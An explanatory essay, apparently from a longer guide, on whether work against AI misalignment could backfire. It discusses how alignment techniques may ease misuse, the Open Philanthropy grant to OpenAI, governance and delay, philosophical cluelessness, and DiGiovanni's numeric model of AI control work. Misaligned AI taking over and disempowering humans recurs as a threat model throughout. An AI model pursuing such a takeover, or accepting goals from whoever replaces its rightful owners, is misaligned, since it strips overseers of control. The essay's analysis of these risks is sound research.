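A would-be dictator can't carry out a long and complicated plan with an AI that ignores instructions. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung argue that alignment could therefore make one catastrophe less likely and another more likely. They discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is better than humans at virtually every intellectual task, and think that several current approaches plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse:

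- Learning from feedback means training a model towards answers that people or another AI rate highly. This makes it more helpful and honest, and so more useful to someone with dangerous aims. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but none has managed to prevent misuse.
- Representation engineering means changing a model's internal representations, for example to make it more honest. The same technique can make it less honest. It requires access to the model's inner workings, so the risk comes mainly from developers and anyone else with that access.
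- Corrigibility means that an AI lets people correct it. An AI that accepts new goals from its owners might also accept them from whoever takes its owners' place.

Constitutional AI, a form of learning from feedback, also makes it easier to train harmful systems, according to the paper that introduced it.

The philosopher Simon Friederich argues that alignment by definition makes AI easier to misuse, since a completely aligned AI does whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that it depends on whose goals the AI shares. An AI aligned with the goals of every being that matters morally would ignore nobody's interests. Alignment also comes in degrees. An AI could be aligned enough not to take over, but not enough to carry out a tyrant's plans. The reverse is also possible, and would be worse. An AI that keeps following its users' goals when those goals change is easier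 to misuse, but one that doesn't may gradually become misaligned.

So the tradeoff depends on the technique. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that research on robustness, which aims to keep an AI's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile conditions, may avoid much of it. They also consider AI control promising. They add that even if alignment always made misuse more likely, it could still be worthwhile, depending on the size of each effect. *Position* (2026) comes to a similar conclusion. It warns that governments might use alignment techniques for censorship, but opposes stopping alignment research, because misaligned systems could do far more harm as they become more autonomous.

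Inchul Yum argues that successful alignment would probably make the world less safe overall. Yum lists good and bad outcomes of developing aligned AI with language models, from better cancer detection to cyberattacks, and judges that the bad ones outweigh the good. Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, replies that most of these outcomes don't depend on alignment. Better cancer detection and more surveillance, for example, are both foreseeable with or without it. An alignment strategy should be judged by the difference it is expected to make to each outcome. Yum's list also leaves out the catastrophe from misaligned AI that alignment is meant to prevent.

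With arbitrary numbers, we can see how much this matters:

| Outcome | Value | Probability without the strategy | Probability with it | Expected difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better cancer detection | 5 | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Mass surveillance | −20 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Attack with advanced bioweapons | −50 | 2% | 3% | −0.5 |
| Misalignment catastrophe | −100 | 10% | 7% | +3 |

The strategy's effect is +2.5. It raises the probability of a bioweapon attack by one percentage point, and would be harmful only if it raised it by more than six. If we left out the last row and added up the expected values of the others with the strategy in place, we would get −3 and wrongly conclude that the strategy was harmful.

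Yum also suggests that misaligned AI is often harmless, citing comically bad translations as an example. Kirk-Giannini accepts that the tradeoff would be bad if misalignment were sure to be harmless, but notes that people who fear a catastrophe are thinking of capable agents, not simple tools. This reply shows what Yum would need to prove, but it doesn't prove Yum's conclusion false. Someone who expects takeover to be very unlikely, or thinks a future under malevolent humans would be even worse than one under AI, could still reach that conclusion.

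### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017, the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that the main reason for the grant was the partnership that came with it. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its work on safety and governance. The foundation thought OpenAI would be extremely important if powerful AI came sooner than expected. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, both technical advisers to the foundation, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to the sister of one of them.

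Critics say OpenAI sped up AI development, leaving the world less time to prepare. If the grant contributed to this, it may have increased the risk it was meant to reduce.

People still disagree about how much difference the grant made. In the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, someone who had reviewed messages from the time and spoken to Karnofsky thought it virtually certain that OpenAI would have started without it. They thought OpenAI would probably have raised money from investors and created its for-profit company sooner, or received more from other donors.

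Another participant compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn. If each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing an extremely impressive model, $30 million buys a 26% chance of at least one success. But if OpenAI could already afford 200 draws, another 30 would raise its chance only from 87% to 90%. The first person thought this was a bad analogy, because AI companies can attract investors with smaller successes along the way.

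The benefits are just as hard to estimate. According to the same person, Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but it is difficult to show what a board member has changed. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) gives a general reason for doubt. In its model of competing developers, subsidising one often makes AI safer if that developer is much more concerned about safety than the others, but can often do harm if it is only somewhat more concerned.

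So even if we knew that OpenAI had made takeover more likely, we could not conclude that the grant had. The grant might have had little effect on OpenAI's speed and improved its decisions somewhat, or the opposite. We can't tell which from the publicly known facts about the grant.

### Which kinds of work are most exposed?

Work against misalignment also includes governance, meaning the rules and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI, and efforts to delay the most dangerous systems. These differ from technical research in how they could backfire:

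| How the work could backfire | Technical research | Governance | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making AI more capable or marketable | Likely for work that makes AI more reliable | Unlikely, unless trusted rules attract customers | Unlikely while the delay lasts |
| Making companies complacent | Possible, especially if they overestimate its success | Possible if the rules are weak | Possible if people do not use the time well |
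| Intensifying races | Possible if companies use safety gains to compete | Possible if the rules leave out some rivals | Likely if only one developer slows down |
| Helping malicious or power-seeking people | Likely for methods that give precise control over AI | Possible if the rules concentrate power | Possible if the least scrupulous developers continue |

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung favour governance partly because many measures would reduce the risks of both takeover and misuse. Their examples include easing competition between developers, requiring outside risk assessments and clarifying who is liable for harm. But some policies involve a tradeoff. If companies publish their models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), more people can misuse the models, but independent researchers can also study them. Keeping the weights secret concentrates power.

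Badly designed rules can also backfire. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models the companies that create general-purpose AI and the specialists who adapt it for particular uses. Weak safety rules that apply only to the specialists can make the final product less safe. Appropriate standards for both groups can make the product safer and improve its performance, because they commit each group to doing its share of the work.

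The case for delay is strongest if alignment is too hard to solve in the time available. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that humanity needs to be able to slow down or halt AI development, and ideally to verify that everyone is complying. Building this ability is less risky than having one careful developer stop alone, which might let a less careful one take the lead. Delay would also postpone any help that AI could give against other dangers, such as pandemics. It reduces the risk of misalignment permanently only if people use the extra time to solve alignment, which would probably involve technical research with the same possible side effects.

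## Why might unknown long-run effects leave two acts incomparable?

People can at least try to estimate the side effects they have thought of, such as complacency, races and misuse. But every act also has effects that nobody can foresee, most of them in the distant future. Philosophers discussed this problem long before anyone applied it to AI, because it seems to arise even for an act as simple as saving someone's life.

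### Lenman's bandit

In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman imagines a bandit, Richard, who raids a village in what is now southern Germany around 100 BC. Richard kills everyone except a pregnant woman, Angie, whom he spares on a whim. Angie is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so if Richard had killed her too, Hitler would never have existed.

Even trivial acts can have effects that spread like this, because they can change who is born. Greaves (2016), in a paper also called *Cluelessness*, gives the example of stopping to help an old lady across the road. The helper gets home slightly later and delays other people by a few seconds along the way. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds is enough for a different sperm to fertilise the egg. Everything the resulting child does, and everything that follows from it, is then partly an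 effect of helping the old lady.

Lenman used this to attack the version of consequentialism on which the right act is the one with the best actual consequences. If we can foresee only a tiny part of an act's consequences, we can hardly ever know which act is right. We could not even know whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. Since we obviously do know that, Lenman concluded that consequentialism is false. One of several replies in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* is that a life is no less valuable because other lives are also at stake, so we still have a strong reason to save someone, however much else may depend on it.

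### Do unforeseeable effects fade or cancel out?

In 1903, G. E. Moore suggested that the effects of an act might become trivial after a while. Greaves thinks this is implausible, because the number of people whose existence depends on the act probably grows with each generation.

Shiller's *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* defends something like Moore's idea, assuming that some events are genuinely random. Putting the three of diamonds on top of a pack before a fair shuffle doesn't change the chance of drawing any card afterwards. Similarly, many generations of chance events may have "shuffled" history after Richard spared Angie. His mercy made Hitler's own birth possible, but it may not have changed the probability that someone just like Hitler would be born. So ordinary acts may hardly change the probability of major events in the far future.

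But tiny changes in probability can matter a great deal to someone who counts all future welfare. Shiller would not count a shift of 10⁻²⁰ as a massive effect. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives, a shift of that size in the probability of extinction changes the expected number of future lives by 10,000.

The unforeseeable good and bad effects of an act will probably not cancel out. Suppose an act has a million such effects, each equally likely to save a life or end one. On average, the total will be about 800 lives away from zero, in one direction or the other. With 100 million effects, it will be about 8,000 lives away. Greaves therefore accepts that we can never be much more than 50% confident that one act will turn out better than another.

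However, the expected value of those million effects is exactly zero, since each is as likely to be good as bad. Helping the old lady might lead to an extra dictator in the 22nd century, but it is equally plausible that walking past her would. The act with the better foreseeable effects therefore still has the higher EV. Greaves calls this kind of uncertainty simple cluelessness and argues that it isn't a problem for people who choose by EV.

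This reasoning depends on a principle of indifference, under which we should treat possibilities as equally likely if we have no more reason to believe one than another. Lenman rejects the principle because it can lead to contradictions. Suppose all you know is that someone is about to take a book from a shelf. If you divide the possible colours into "red" and "not red", the principle gives a 50% chance that the book is red. If you instead list ten colours, including red, it gives 10%.

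Greaves replies that we need only restrict the principle. Without some version of it, we couldn't say that an unfamiliar coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and doctors couldn't draw the usual conclusions from medical trials. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, so that even simple cases remain a problem. But the old lady's case does seem different from the book's. The two stories about the dictator differ only in which act leads to him, whereas there is no natural way to divide up colours.

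### Reasons on both sides

In what Greaves calls complex cluelessness, we have some reasons to think that one act's unforeseeable effects would tend to be substantially better than the other's, and other reasons to think the opposite. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

The same problem can arise when you choose a job. Suppose one offer would keep you close to your family and friends, while the other is in a distant city and might lead to a more interesting career. Each could shape the next 40 years in ways you can't foresee. But the reasons for expecting a better life in one place don't match the reasons for expecting it in the other one for one, so you can't just assume they cancel out.

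Greaves's main example is bednets. Preventing a child's death affects the size of the population, both directly and by changing how many children other parents have. Foreign donations for healthcare might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide it. Together, these effects could matter far more than the benefit to the child. There are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few, but they are different kinds of argument, and nothing about them makes 50% the right probability that a larger population would be better. The arguments about whether alignment work makes AI races more or less dangerous are similar.

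But Greaves has doubts about her own account. People face choices with this structure all the time, such as whether to have children or which degree to take, and most are not especially troubled by having to use their judgement. She suggests that effective altruists may be wrong to worry so much about cluelessness, or that these three conditions don't fully explain what troubles them.

### A deadlock in numbers

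If nobody can say how to weigh the reasons, it is unclear what probabilities to use. One answer is that each person should still settle on precise probabilities and maximise EV. Greaves thinks this may be right, but she explores an alternative in which a rational person has imprecise credences. These are degrees of belief represented by a set of probability functions, called a representor, instead of a single function. Each function gives a precise probability to every possibility, and the set includes every function that the evidence supports at least as well as any other.

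The charity that was unsure whether its chance of success was 5% or 15% could average the two because it had reason to weight them equally. Someone with imprecise credences has no justified weights for the different probabilities, so they can't take an average.

Suppose act A saves ten children and act B does nothing. Saving the children makes the population larger, and this will make the distant future either better or worse by the equivalent of 100 lives. The representor contains two functions. An optimistic one gives a 60% chance that the effect is good, and a pessimistic one gives 40%. If B has a value of 0, then the EV of A is

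optimistic: 10 + 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 30

pessimistic: 10 + 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −10

According to the maximality rule, one act is better than another only if it has higher EV under every function in the representor. A has higher EV than B under the optimistic function and lower EV under the pessimistic one, so neither act is better. To be equally good, they would need the same EV under both functions, which they don't have, and they are therefore incomparable.

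We might expect a small bonus to break the deadlock, as it would if the acts were exactly equal. But it doesn't:

| Version of A | EV, optimistic | EV, pessimistic | Compared with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves 10 children | 30 | −10 | Incomparable |
| Saves 15 children | 35 | −5 | Incomparable |
| Saves 5 children | 25 | −15 | Incomparable |
| Saves 25 children | 45 | 5 | Better |

Philosophers call this insensitivity to mild sweetening. The bonus has to be worth more than 10 lives to make A better than B, because A is worse by 10 lives under the pessimistic function. The higher the long-run stakes, the larger the bonus has to be. If the disputed effect on the future were worth 100 billion lives instead of 100, the EV of A would be roughly minus 20 billion under the pessimistic function and plus 20 billion under the other. The ten children would then also be only a mild sweetening.

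Some acts remain comparable when credences are imprecise. In an example with two probability functions, the EV of saving 10 children is −10 under one and 30 under the other, while the EV of saving 15 is −5 and 35, respectively. Although the two ranges of EVs overlap, saving 15 is clearly better because its EV is five higher under both functions. Whether two acts are comparable depends on whether the difference between their EVs has the same sign under every function.

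When two acts are incomparable, the maximality rule permits either, so the choice between them is arbitrary. Greaves doubts that this arbitrariness fully explains why such choices feel so uncomfortable, because most people are happy to pick at random between options they know are equally good. A stricter rule would permit an act only if it was best under every function, but often no act would pass. Greaves finds a third view more promising, on which there is no definite fact about whether a clueless person may choose a given act.

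### Bednets and Batkid

*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) applies the maximality rule to a comparison that effective altruists usually consider easy, between the Make-A-Wish Foundation and the Against Malaria Foundation. Make-A-Wish grants wishes to seriously ill children at an average cost of about $7,500. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bednets, and Mogensen cites an estimate that it saves a young child's life for about $4,500. The average wish therefore costs about as much as saving 1.7 lives.

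This comparison includes only the immediate effects. Mogensen finds that the evidence on population is mixed. Many studies show that when fewer children die, parents have fewer children, but some find that births fall by less than deaths. More people might put more strain on the environment, or they might invent more. Better health may also speed up economic growth. All of these effects could slightly change the risk of human extinction.

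A slight change would be enough. If there will be 10¹⁴ future lives with good welfare, the restricted estimate that Greaves and MacAskill use, then raising the probability of extinction by two in 100 trillion costs

2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 10¹⁴ = 2 lives,

which is more than the bednets save for the price of a wish. Nobody has evidence precise enough to rule out an effect this small in either direction. Mogensen therefore thinks that a reasonable representor will contain some functions that favour the bednets and some that favour Make-A-Wish. Under the maximality rule, someone who cares only about impartial welfare does not have to prefer the bednets. They don't have to prefer Make-A-Wish either.

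Under the maximality rule, Make-A-Wish is ruled out only if a single alternative is better under every function. Family planning would be a better option for someone worried about population growth, but it doesn't rule out Make-A-Wish because it may be worse if population growth is beneficial. Mogensen expects to reach the same conclusion about other charities that effective altruists recommend for helping people in poverty. He is also sceptical that impartial altruists have to choose projects aimed at the far future, including those on AI, because there is little evidence that such projects achieve their ultimate aims.

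Mogensen admits he can't prove that a reasonable representor has to be so wide. Philosophers have no accepted theory of how wide it should be, and not knowing the chance of something doesn't automatically make one's credence imprecise. Suppose you pick a coin from an urn in which every coin biased towards heads is matched by one equally biased towards tails. You don't know how biased your coin is, but the probability of heads is exactly 50%. Mogensen relies mainly on the intuition that our evidence about the far future is much less symmetrical than this.

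He also argues only that the maximality rule is too plausible to dismiss, partly because it doesn't create a preference where the functions disagree. He is even inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are correct, but he knows of no decision theory that supports them without understating our uncertainty about the long run.

Buhler (2025), in *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen’s Maximal Cluelessness*, objects that Mogensen doesn't justify this inclination. Buhler also thinks Mogensen understates the uncertainty by leaving out what aliens might do with the resources humans don't use, as well as important considerations that nobody has discovered yet.

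### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Population growth is at least a familiar consideration, but *Bracketing Cluelessness* points out that we are unaware of most of the possible consequences of our acts, and usually can't assign precise probabilities to the rest without being arbitrary. DiGiovanni bases a more general argument for incomparability on our unawareness of possible consequences.

Unawareness comes in two forms. There may be outcomes that nobody has conceived of, just as nobody in the Middle Ages conceived of a pandemic caused by a laboratory accident. People have conceived of other outcomes only coarsely. For example, "misaligned AI takes over" describes an enormous number of futures, some much better than others, and nobody can list them all.

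Impartial altruists care about the welfare of every being in every place and time, so the details they can't specify are the ones that determine how good the outcome is. Missing details don't always matter this much. Nobody can predict exactly where on the table a die will stop, but a bet on the roll depends only on which number faces up.

DiGiovanni restated the argument in 2026 as three premises:

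- The normative premise is about what justifies preferring act A to act B on impartial grounds. It isn't enough that A seems good or follows a sensible rule. We must expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give A the higher EV.
- The conceptual premise is that if our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no grounds for expecting this idealised self to give A a higher EV than B, a lower one or the same one. The acts are then incomparable.
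- The empirical premise is that our understanding really is this coarse, for any two acts.

Concern for impartial welfare therefore never justifies preferring one act to another. This conclusion is much stronger than Mogensen's, mostly because the empirical premise differs.

A small calculation shows how much depends on it. Suppose someone gives a 90% probability to the futures on their list and 10% to the catch-all for everything else. In the listed futures, an act does 1 unit of good on average. If its average effect in the catch-all could be anything from −20 to 20, its EV ranges from

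0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1

to

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9,

so the act is incomparable with one whose value is 0. But if we had good reason to think that the effect in the catch-all was between −5 and 5, the EV would range from 0.4 to 1.4, and the act would be better. (DiGiovanni rejects the common assumption that effects we are unaware of cancel out, which would make the catch-all irrelevant.) So unawareness alone does not lead to incomparability. It has to be severe.

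### How severe is our unawareness?

DiGiovanni gives several reasons to think that unknown long-run effects can leave two acts incomparable. One is that we can't analyse the future in enough detail to evaluate it precisely. We can divide "AI takeover" by the kind of goals the AI has, and then divide each kind again, but we will run out of time and ideas long before the categories are specific enough.

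We also don't discover new possibilities at random. DiGiovanni suggests that people are more likely to think of hypotheses they find interesting, so the ones we know about may be a poor guide to the rest. Similarly, you learn much less about the balls left in an urn if a friend hands you only the prettiest ones than if you draw blindly. This selection is a good reason not to assume that the unknown possibilities resemble the known ones, although it doesn't show how much the unknown ones matter.

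Another problem is that nobody can get feedback on whether a policy improved welfare across the universe over the next billion years, whereas doctors can find out whether a treatment worked. Some forecasters have impressive records, which shows that human judgement can handle more complexity than one might expect. However, they earned those records on questions such as how long a war will last, which depend on fairly familiar human behaviour. DiGiovanni doubts that this skill carries over to the development of superintelligence or the settlement of space. He notes that the best forecasters' estimates of the risk from AI still differ by several orders of magnitude after long debate.

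The indirect evidence we have is discouraging, because people have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their earlier verdicts. Greaves and MacAskill themselves observe that someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the far future might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, without ever considering the benefits of science. DiGiovanni gives more recent examples. Telling people that farmed animals are intelligent seems kind, but if they respond by eating a larger number of smaller animals, it probably increases suffering. Early warnings about the dangers of advanced AI may have encouraged people to found the companies that are now building it.

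These examples show that reasonable verdicts can be wrong for reasons nobody has considered. We can't estimate from them how often this happens, because DiGiovanni chose cases in which the verdict was reversed. We would also need to count the verdicts that have held up. Someone who has followed these debates for years without meeting a new consideration of this kind may doubt that many remain, but a medieval scholar might have felt equally confident while many were still undiscovered.

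### What the argument does not claim

DiGiovanni accepts that we have impartial reasons for doing things, such as preventing a child's death from malaria, though some critics have read him as denying this. But he denies that the balance of all our reasons favours either side. So pointing to a good effect of an act doesn't refute him. A critic has to show that the reasons for the act outweigh the reasons against it, including reasons they know about only vaguely.

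DiGiovanni also doesn't think a mere possibility can defeat a choice. Buying bednets might lead to a disaster that nobody has imagined, but so might not buying them, and if that were all we knew, the case would be like that of the old lady crossing the road. He claims that we also have some evidence that we are missing weighty considerations on both sides, but that it doesn't show which are weightier. Ignoring everything we haven't thought of wouldn't solve the problem either, because the possibilities we have thought of would still be too coarse.

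Appealing to our idealised selves only requires us to have an expectation about what they would conclude, not to know it. They might be able to predict exactly how a coin will land, but we can still give heads a 50% chance. Similarly, if we had exactly as much reason to think they would give an act an EV of −100 as 100, and likewise for every other number and its negative, we should expect an EV of zero.

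DiGiovanni objects only to relying on a direct feeling that one act has better consequences for the whole universe, not to intuition or informal reasoning in general. A person can be sure that a sandwich is safe to eat without a formal model of everything that could go wrong, because we understand roughly how sandwiches affect people and have eaten a lot of them. Nobody has that kind of understanding or experience of the universe.

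DiGiovanni thinks these cases differ in degree. Two acts become incomparable when the result of comparing them depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing details. This gives him an answer to Greaves's puzzle about everyday decisions. Someone choosing between two job offers may know enough to compare how they would affect their own life, even if they have no idea which would be better for the world over the next million years. But he can't say exactly where the threshold for incomparability lies, and he accepts that we can only judge informally how imprecise our estimates are. Someone could therefore agree with his first two premises and still reject the conclusion for a particular choice, such as whether to work against misalignment, by showing that the same option has the higher EV on every defensible estimate.

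## What happens when the case is put into numbers?

DiGiovanni applies this standard to a hypothetical person who wants to increase total welfare and is considering work on AI control. The intended effects seem good, and the work might inspire other people to take up AI safety. But it also raises the usual worries about complacency and races, and those people might otherwise have found a better way to reduce the risk. Even if the work prevents an AI takeover, humans might be more stubborn or less cooperative than AIs when deciding what to do with the future.

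DiGiovanni's model gives each of these worries a number, to see whether the work has higher EV than inaction on every reasonable estimate.

### A set of expected values

An ordinary expected value (EV) needs one probability and one value for each future. DiGiovanni replaces it with unawareness-inclusive expected value (UEV), which is a set of EVs, one for each way of filling in the missing details that fits our evidence.

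Take the coarse hypothesis "misaligned AI takes over". We can split it into more specific ones, for instance that the AI turns everything within reach into paperclips, or that it leaves humans 1% of what it can reach. Suppose these are worth 0 and 0.5. We don't know how to weigh them, so we use more than one probability function. In DiGiovanni's example, one function gives 80% to the paperclips and 20% to the alternative, and another does the reverse. The EV of a takeover is then

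0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1

under one function and

0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

under the other. We keep both results. Doing the same for every other hypothesis, including the catch-all, gives the UEV of an act, and we can then compare acts by the maximality rule.

The more specific hypotheses are still coarse, so the values we give them are arbitrary too. DiGiovanni accepts this and calls the model the least bad way to formalise a vague state of mind. He also notes that the argument doesn't depend on imprecise probabilities for the broad futures. Someone could be sure that the chance of takeover is exactly 10% and still have a UEV with many members, because they don't know how good or bad a takeover would be.

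### The four futures

The model assumes that the work matters mainly through its effect on which future gets locked in. It has these ranges:

| Future | What happens | Change in probability | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue | AIs that have disempowered humans lock in their values, and settlement of space begins | −0.02 to 0.01 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent | The same, but with the values of relatively benevolent humans | −0.005 to 0.01 | 0.2 to 2 |
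| Malevolent | The same, but with the values of relatively malevolent humans | Whatever makes the changes add up to zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Other | Anything else | −0.021 to 0.026 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

A change of 0.01 is one percentage point, and the values for Rogue set the scale for the other values. "Other" covers very different outcomes, such as a war that prevents anyone on Earth from settling space, settlement that starts before any lock-in, and a disaster after which intelligent life has to evolve again. DiGiovanni groups them to keep the model simple. He says he would welcome an argument that a more detailed model allows a comparison after all.

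He says the numbers are "pulled out of thin air", and that this is the point. He claims only that we have no reason to adopt much narrower ranges. He responds to the objection that the ranges are arbitrary by saying that a single number would be more arbitrary.

The changes in probability are huge for one project. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by 0.00001, which is one 2,000th of 0.02. But dividing every change by 2,000 just divides the total by 2,000, so a positive total stays positive.

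### One case in full

Suppose the work makes takeover two percentage points less likely. One point goes to Benevolent, 0.9 to Other and 0.1 to Malevolent. DiGiovanni calculates the total for two different values of Benevolent:

| Future | Change in probability | Value | Contribution if Benevolent is worth 2.0 | Contribution if Benevolent is worth 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue | −0.020 | 0.7 | −0.0140 | −0.0140 |
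| Benevolent | +0.010 | 2.0 or 0.2 | +0.0200 | +0.0020 |
| Malevolent | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.0002 | −0.0002 |
| Other | +0.009 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |

The work prevents just as many takeovers in both versions, so the sign depends entirely on how good a future under benevolent humans would be. This is a failure of outcome robustness. To find the value at which the work breaks even, we set the gain from Benevolent equal to the combined loss from Rogue and Malevolent:

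0.01 × v = 0.0142, so v = 1.42

Benevolent therefore has to be worth about twice as much as Rogue. This may seem strange, since we might expect preventing a takeover to be good whenever humans would do better than the AIs. But only half of the probability taken from Rogue goes to Benevolent, and nearly all the rest goes to futures worth nothing. If all of it went to Benevolent, the calculation would be

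0.02 × v = 0.02 × 0.7, so v = 0.7

and humans would only have to do better than the AIs.

The ranges don't allow this, because the probability of Benevolent can rise by at most 0.01. If work lowers the chance of takeover by 0.02, at least half of that probability must go to other outcomes. Yet DiGiovanni finds it plausible that if the work prevents a takeover, benevolent humans will be in charge instead. He gives no separate argument for the 0.01 limit, and a critic could reasonably ask for one.

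### When the work itself goes wrong

The other examples are about implementation robustness:

| Case | Δp, Rogue | Δp, Benevolent | Δp, Malevolent | Δp, Other | v, Rogue | v, Benevolent | v, Malevolent | v, Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover becomes less likely | −0.005 | +0.010 | +0.005 | −0.010 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 | +0.0005 |
| Takeover becomes more likely | +0.005 | +0.010 | +0.005 | −0.020 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.0045 |
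| Benevolent humans replace the AIs | −0.002 | +0.002 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.0010 |
| Mostly something else replaces them | −0.002 | +0.0004 | 0 | +0.0016 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.0003 |

In the second row, the work backfires and makes takeover more likely. Rogue is worth 0 here, so the harm comes from lowering the probability of Other, which is worth 0.5. If Other were worth less than 0.275, the total would be positive even though the work had backfired.

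In the last row, the work makes takeover less likely, but four-fifths of the probability taken from takeover goes to Other, which is now worse than takeover. Other might be a war that ended civilisation, for example. With these values, the work is better than inaction if more than 37.5% of the probability taken from takeover goes to Benevolent.

### What an average would say

Some of these totals are positive and some are negative, so the maximality rule doesn't rank the work above inaction or below it. DiGiovanni stops there, but we can also see what happens if we average his ranges. If we take the midpoint of each range as its average, and treat the values as independent of the changes in probability, the total is

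−0.005 × 0.5 + 0.0025 × 1.1 + 0 × (−0.2) + 0.0025 × 0.65 = +0.0019

with the terms in the order Rogue, Benevolent, Malevolent, Other. Someone who averages should therefore do the work.

DiGiovanni rejects averaging, whether the weights are equal or chosen by intuition, because he thinks we don't know enough to justify either choice. He adds that even if there were one correct way to average a range, we would first need to justify the range itself.

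Moving one invented number by half a percentage point can reverse the recommendation. Suppose the change in the probability of Other could be as low as −0.026 instead of −0.021. Nobody could say that this is a worse guess, and it makes the range symmetrical around zero. The midpoint for Other falls from 0.0025 to 0, and the 0.0025 goes to Malevolent. The average is then −0.00025, so the recommendation flips. The maximality rule gives no ranking in either case.

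In this model, the average of +0.0019 mostly reflects how someone happened to round their guesses. Such an average might be informative if we had good evidence for the endpoints.

### Which guesses decide the sign?

We can start from the midpoints and move one factor at a time to each end of its range, with Malevolent taking up any change in probability that is left over:

| Factor | Total at the low end | Total at the high end |
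|---|---|---|
| Change in probability of Rogue | −0.0086 | +0.0124 |
| Change in probability of Benevolent | −0.0079 | +0.0116 |
| Change in probability of Other | −0.0181 | +0.0219 |
| Value of Rogue | +0.0044 | −0.0006 |
| Value of Benevolent | −0.0004 | +0.0041 |
| Value of Malevolent | +0.0019 | +0.0019 |
| Value of Other | −0.0003 | +0.0040 |

Every factor except the value of Malevolent can change the sign by itself. That value makes no difference here because Malevolent's probability doesn't change at the midpoints. The change in the probability of Other matters most, which is awkward because Other is the future we know least about.

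The total depends heavily on which future absorbs the change in Rogue's probability. The top row looks wrong, since the total is lowest when the work prevents the most takeovers. With Benevolent and Other fixed, any further probability taken from Rogue has to go to malevolent humans, which is a worse outcome. If Other absorbs the difference instead, the totals make more sense. They are +0.0041 when the work makes takeover two points less likely and −0.0004 when it makes takeover one point more likely.

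### Does the model exaggerate the spread?

The more freely the factors can vary, the wider the range of totals. These are the lowest and highest totals under different assumptions:

| Assumption | Lowest total | Highest total |
|---|---|---|
| All the factors vary freely | −0.0845 | +0.0920 |
| The probability of Malevolent stays the same | −0.0350 | +0.0365 |
| The values vary, but the changes in probability are at their midpoints | −0.0050 | +0.0088 |
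| The changes in probability vary, but the values are at their midpoints and Malevolent's probability stays the same | −0.0038 | +0.0075 |

Some of the combinations in the top row seem implausible. In the best one, AI control research makes takeover one percentage point *more* likely and gets much of its value from making malevolent lock-in 4.6 points less likely. It is hard to see why it would do that. Keeping the probability of Malevolent fixed shrinks the spread by about 60%. But DiGiovanni's argument doesn't depend on these extremes, because the sign still varies in his own examples, where the probability of Malevolent never changes by more than half a point.

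He also treats the values of the futures as independent, which he describes as a simplification. Some unknowns would affect several futures in the same way. If computers can't be conscious, for example, digital minds have no experiences whether humans or AIs create them. Treating the values as independent lets us combine the best possible Rogue future with the worst possible Benevolent one, even if the two couldn't both be true.

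Suppose the work moves 0.02 of probability from Rogue to Benevolent and has no other effect. If the values of the two futures are independent, the total could be anywhere from −0.016 to +0.04. If Rogue is always worth half as much as Benevolent, however good Benevolent turns out to be, the total is between +0.002 and +0.02, and the work is clearly better than inaction. This assumes we know the ratio between the two values, which is a large part of the dispute. Some unknowns could also raise one future's value relative to the other's, such as whether humans or AIs would reflect more carefully before locking in their values.

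Greaves and MacAskill think the reasonable estimates are much closer together. As DiGiovanni notes, they doubt that a reasonable representor contains any function on which work on AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. He replies that they understate how badly the work could backfire. Their lower limit is a small benefit and his is a harm, so they mainly disagree about whether the set should include negative estimates.

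A project that works as intended could still do harm by replacing something else. DiGiovanni describes a case in which your choice changes what another person does. Say your project does 1 unit of good under every probability function, but it leads a colleague to drop a project worth anything from −5 to 5. The total effect of your choice is then between −4 and 6. Your project is no longer clearly better than inaction, even though the colleague's project was not clearly good in the first place.

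One could also accept the ranges but object to the rule. *A note against the maximality rule* (2026) argues that the rule depends only on the ends of a range and ignores the relative likelihood of the values in between. In the model, a single estimate of −0.0003 prevents a ranking, even if every other estimate is well above zero.

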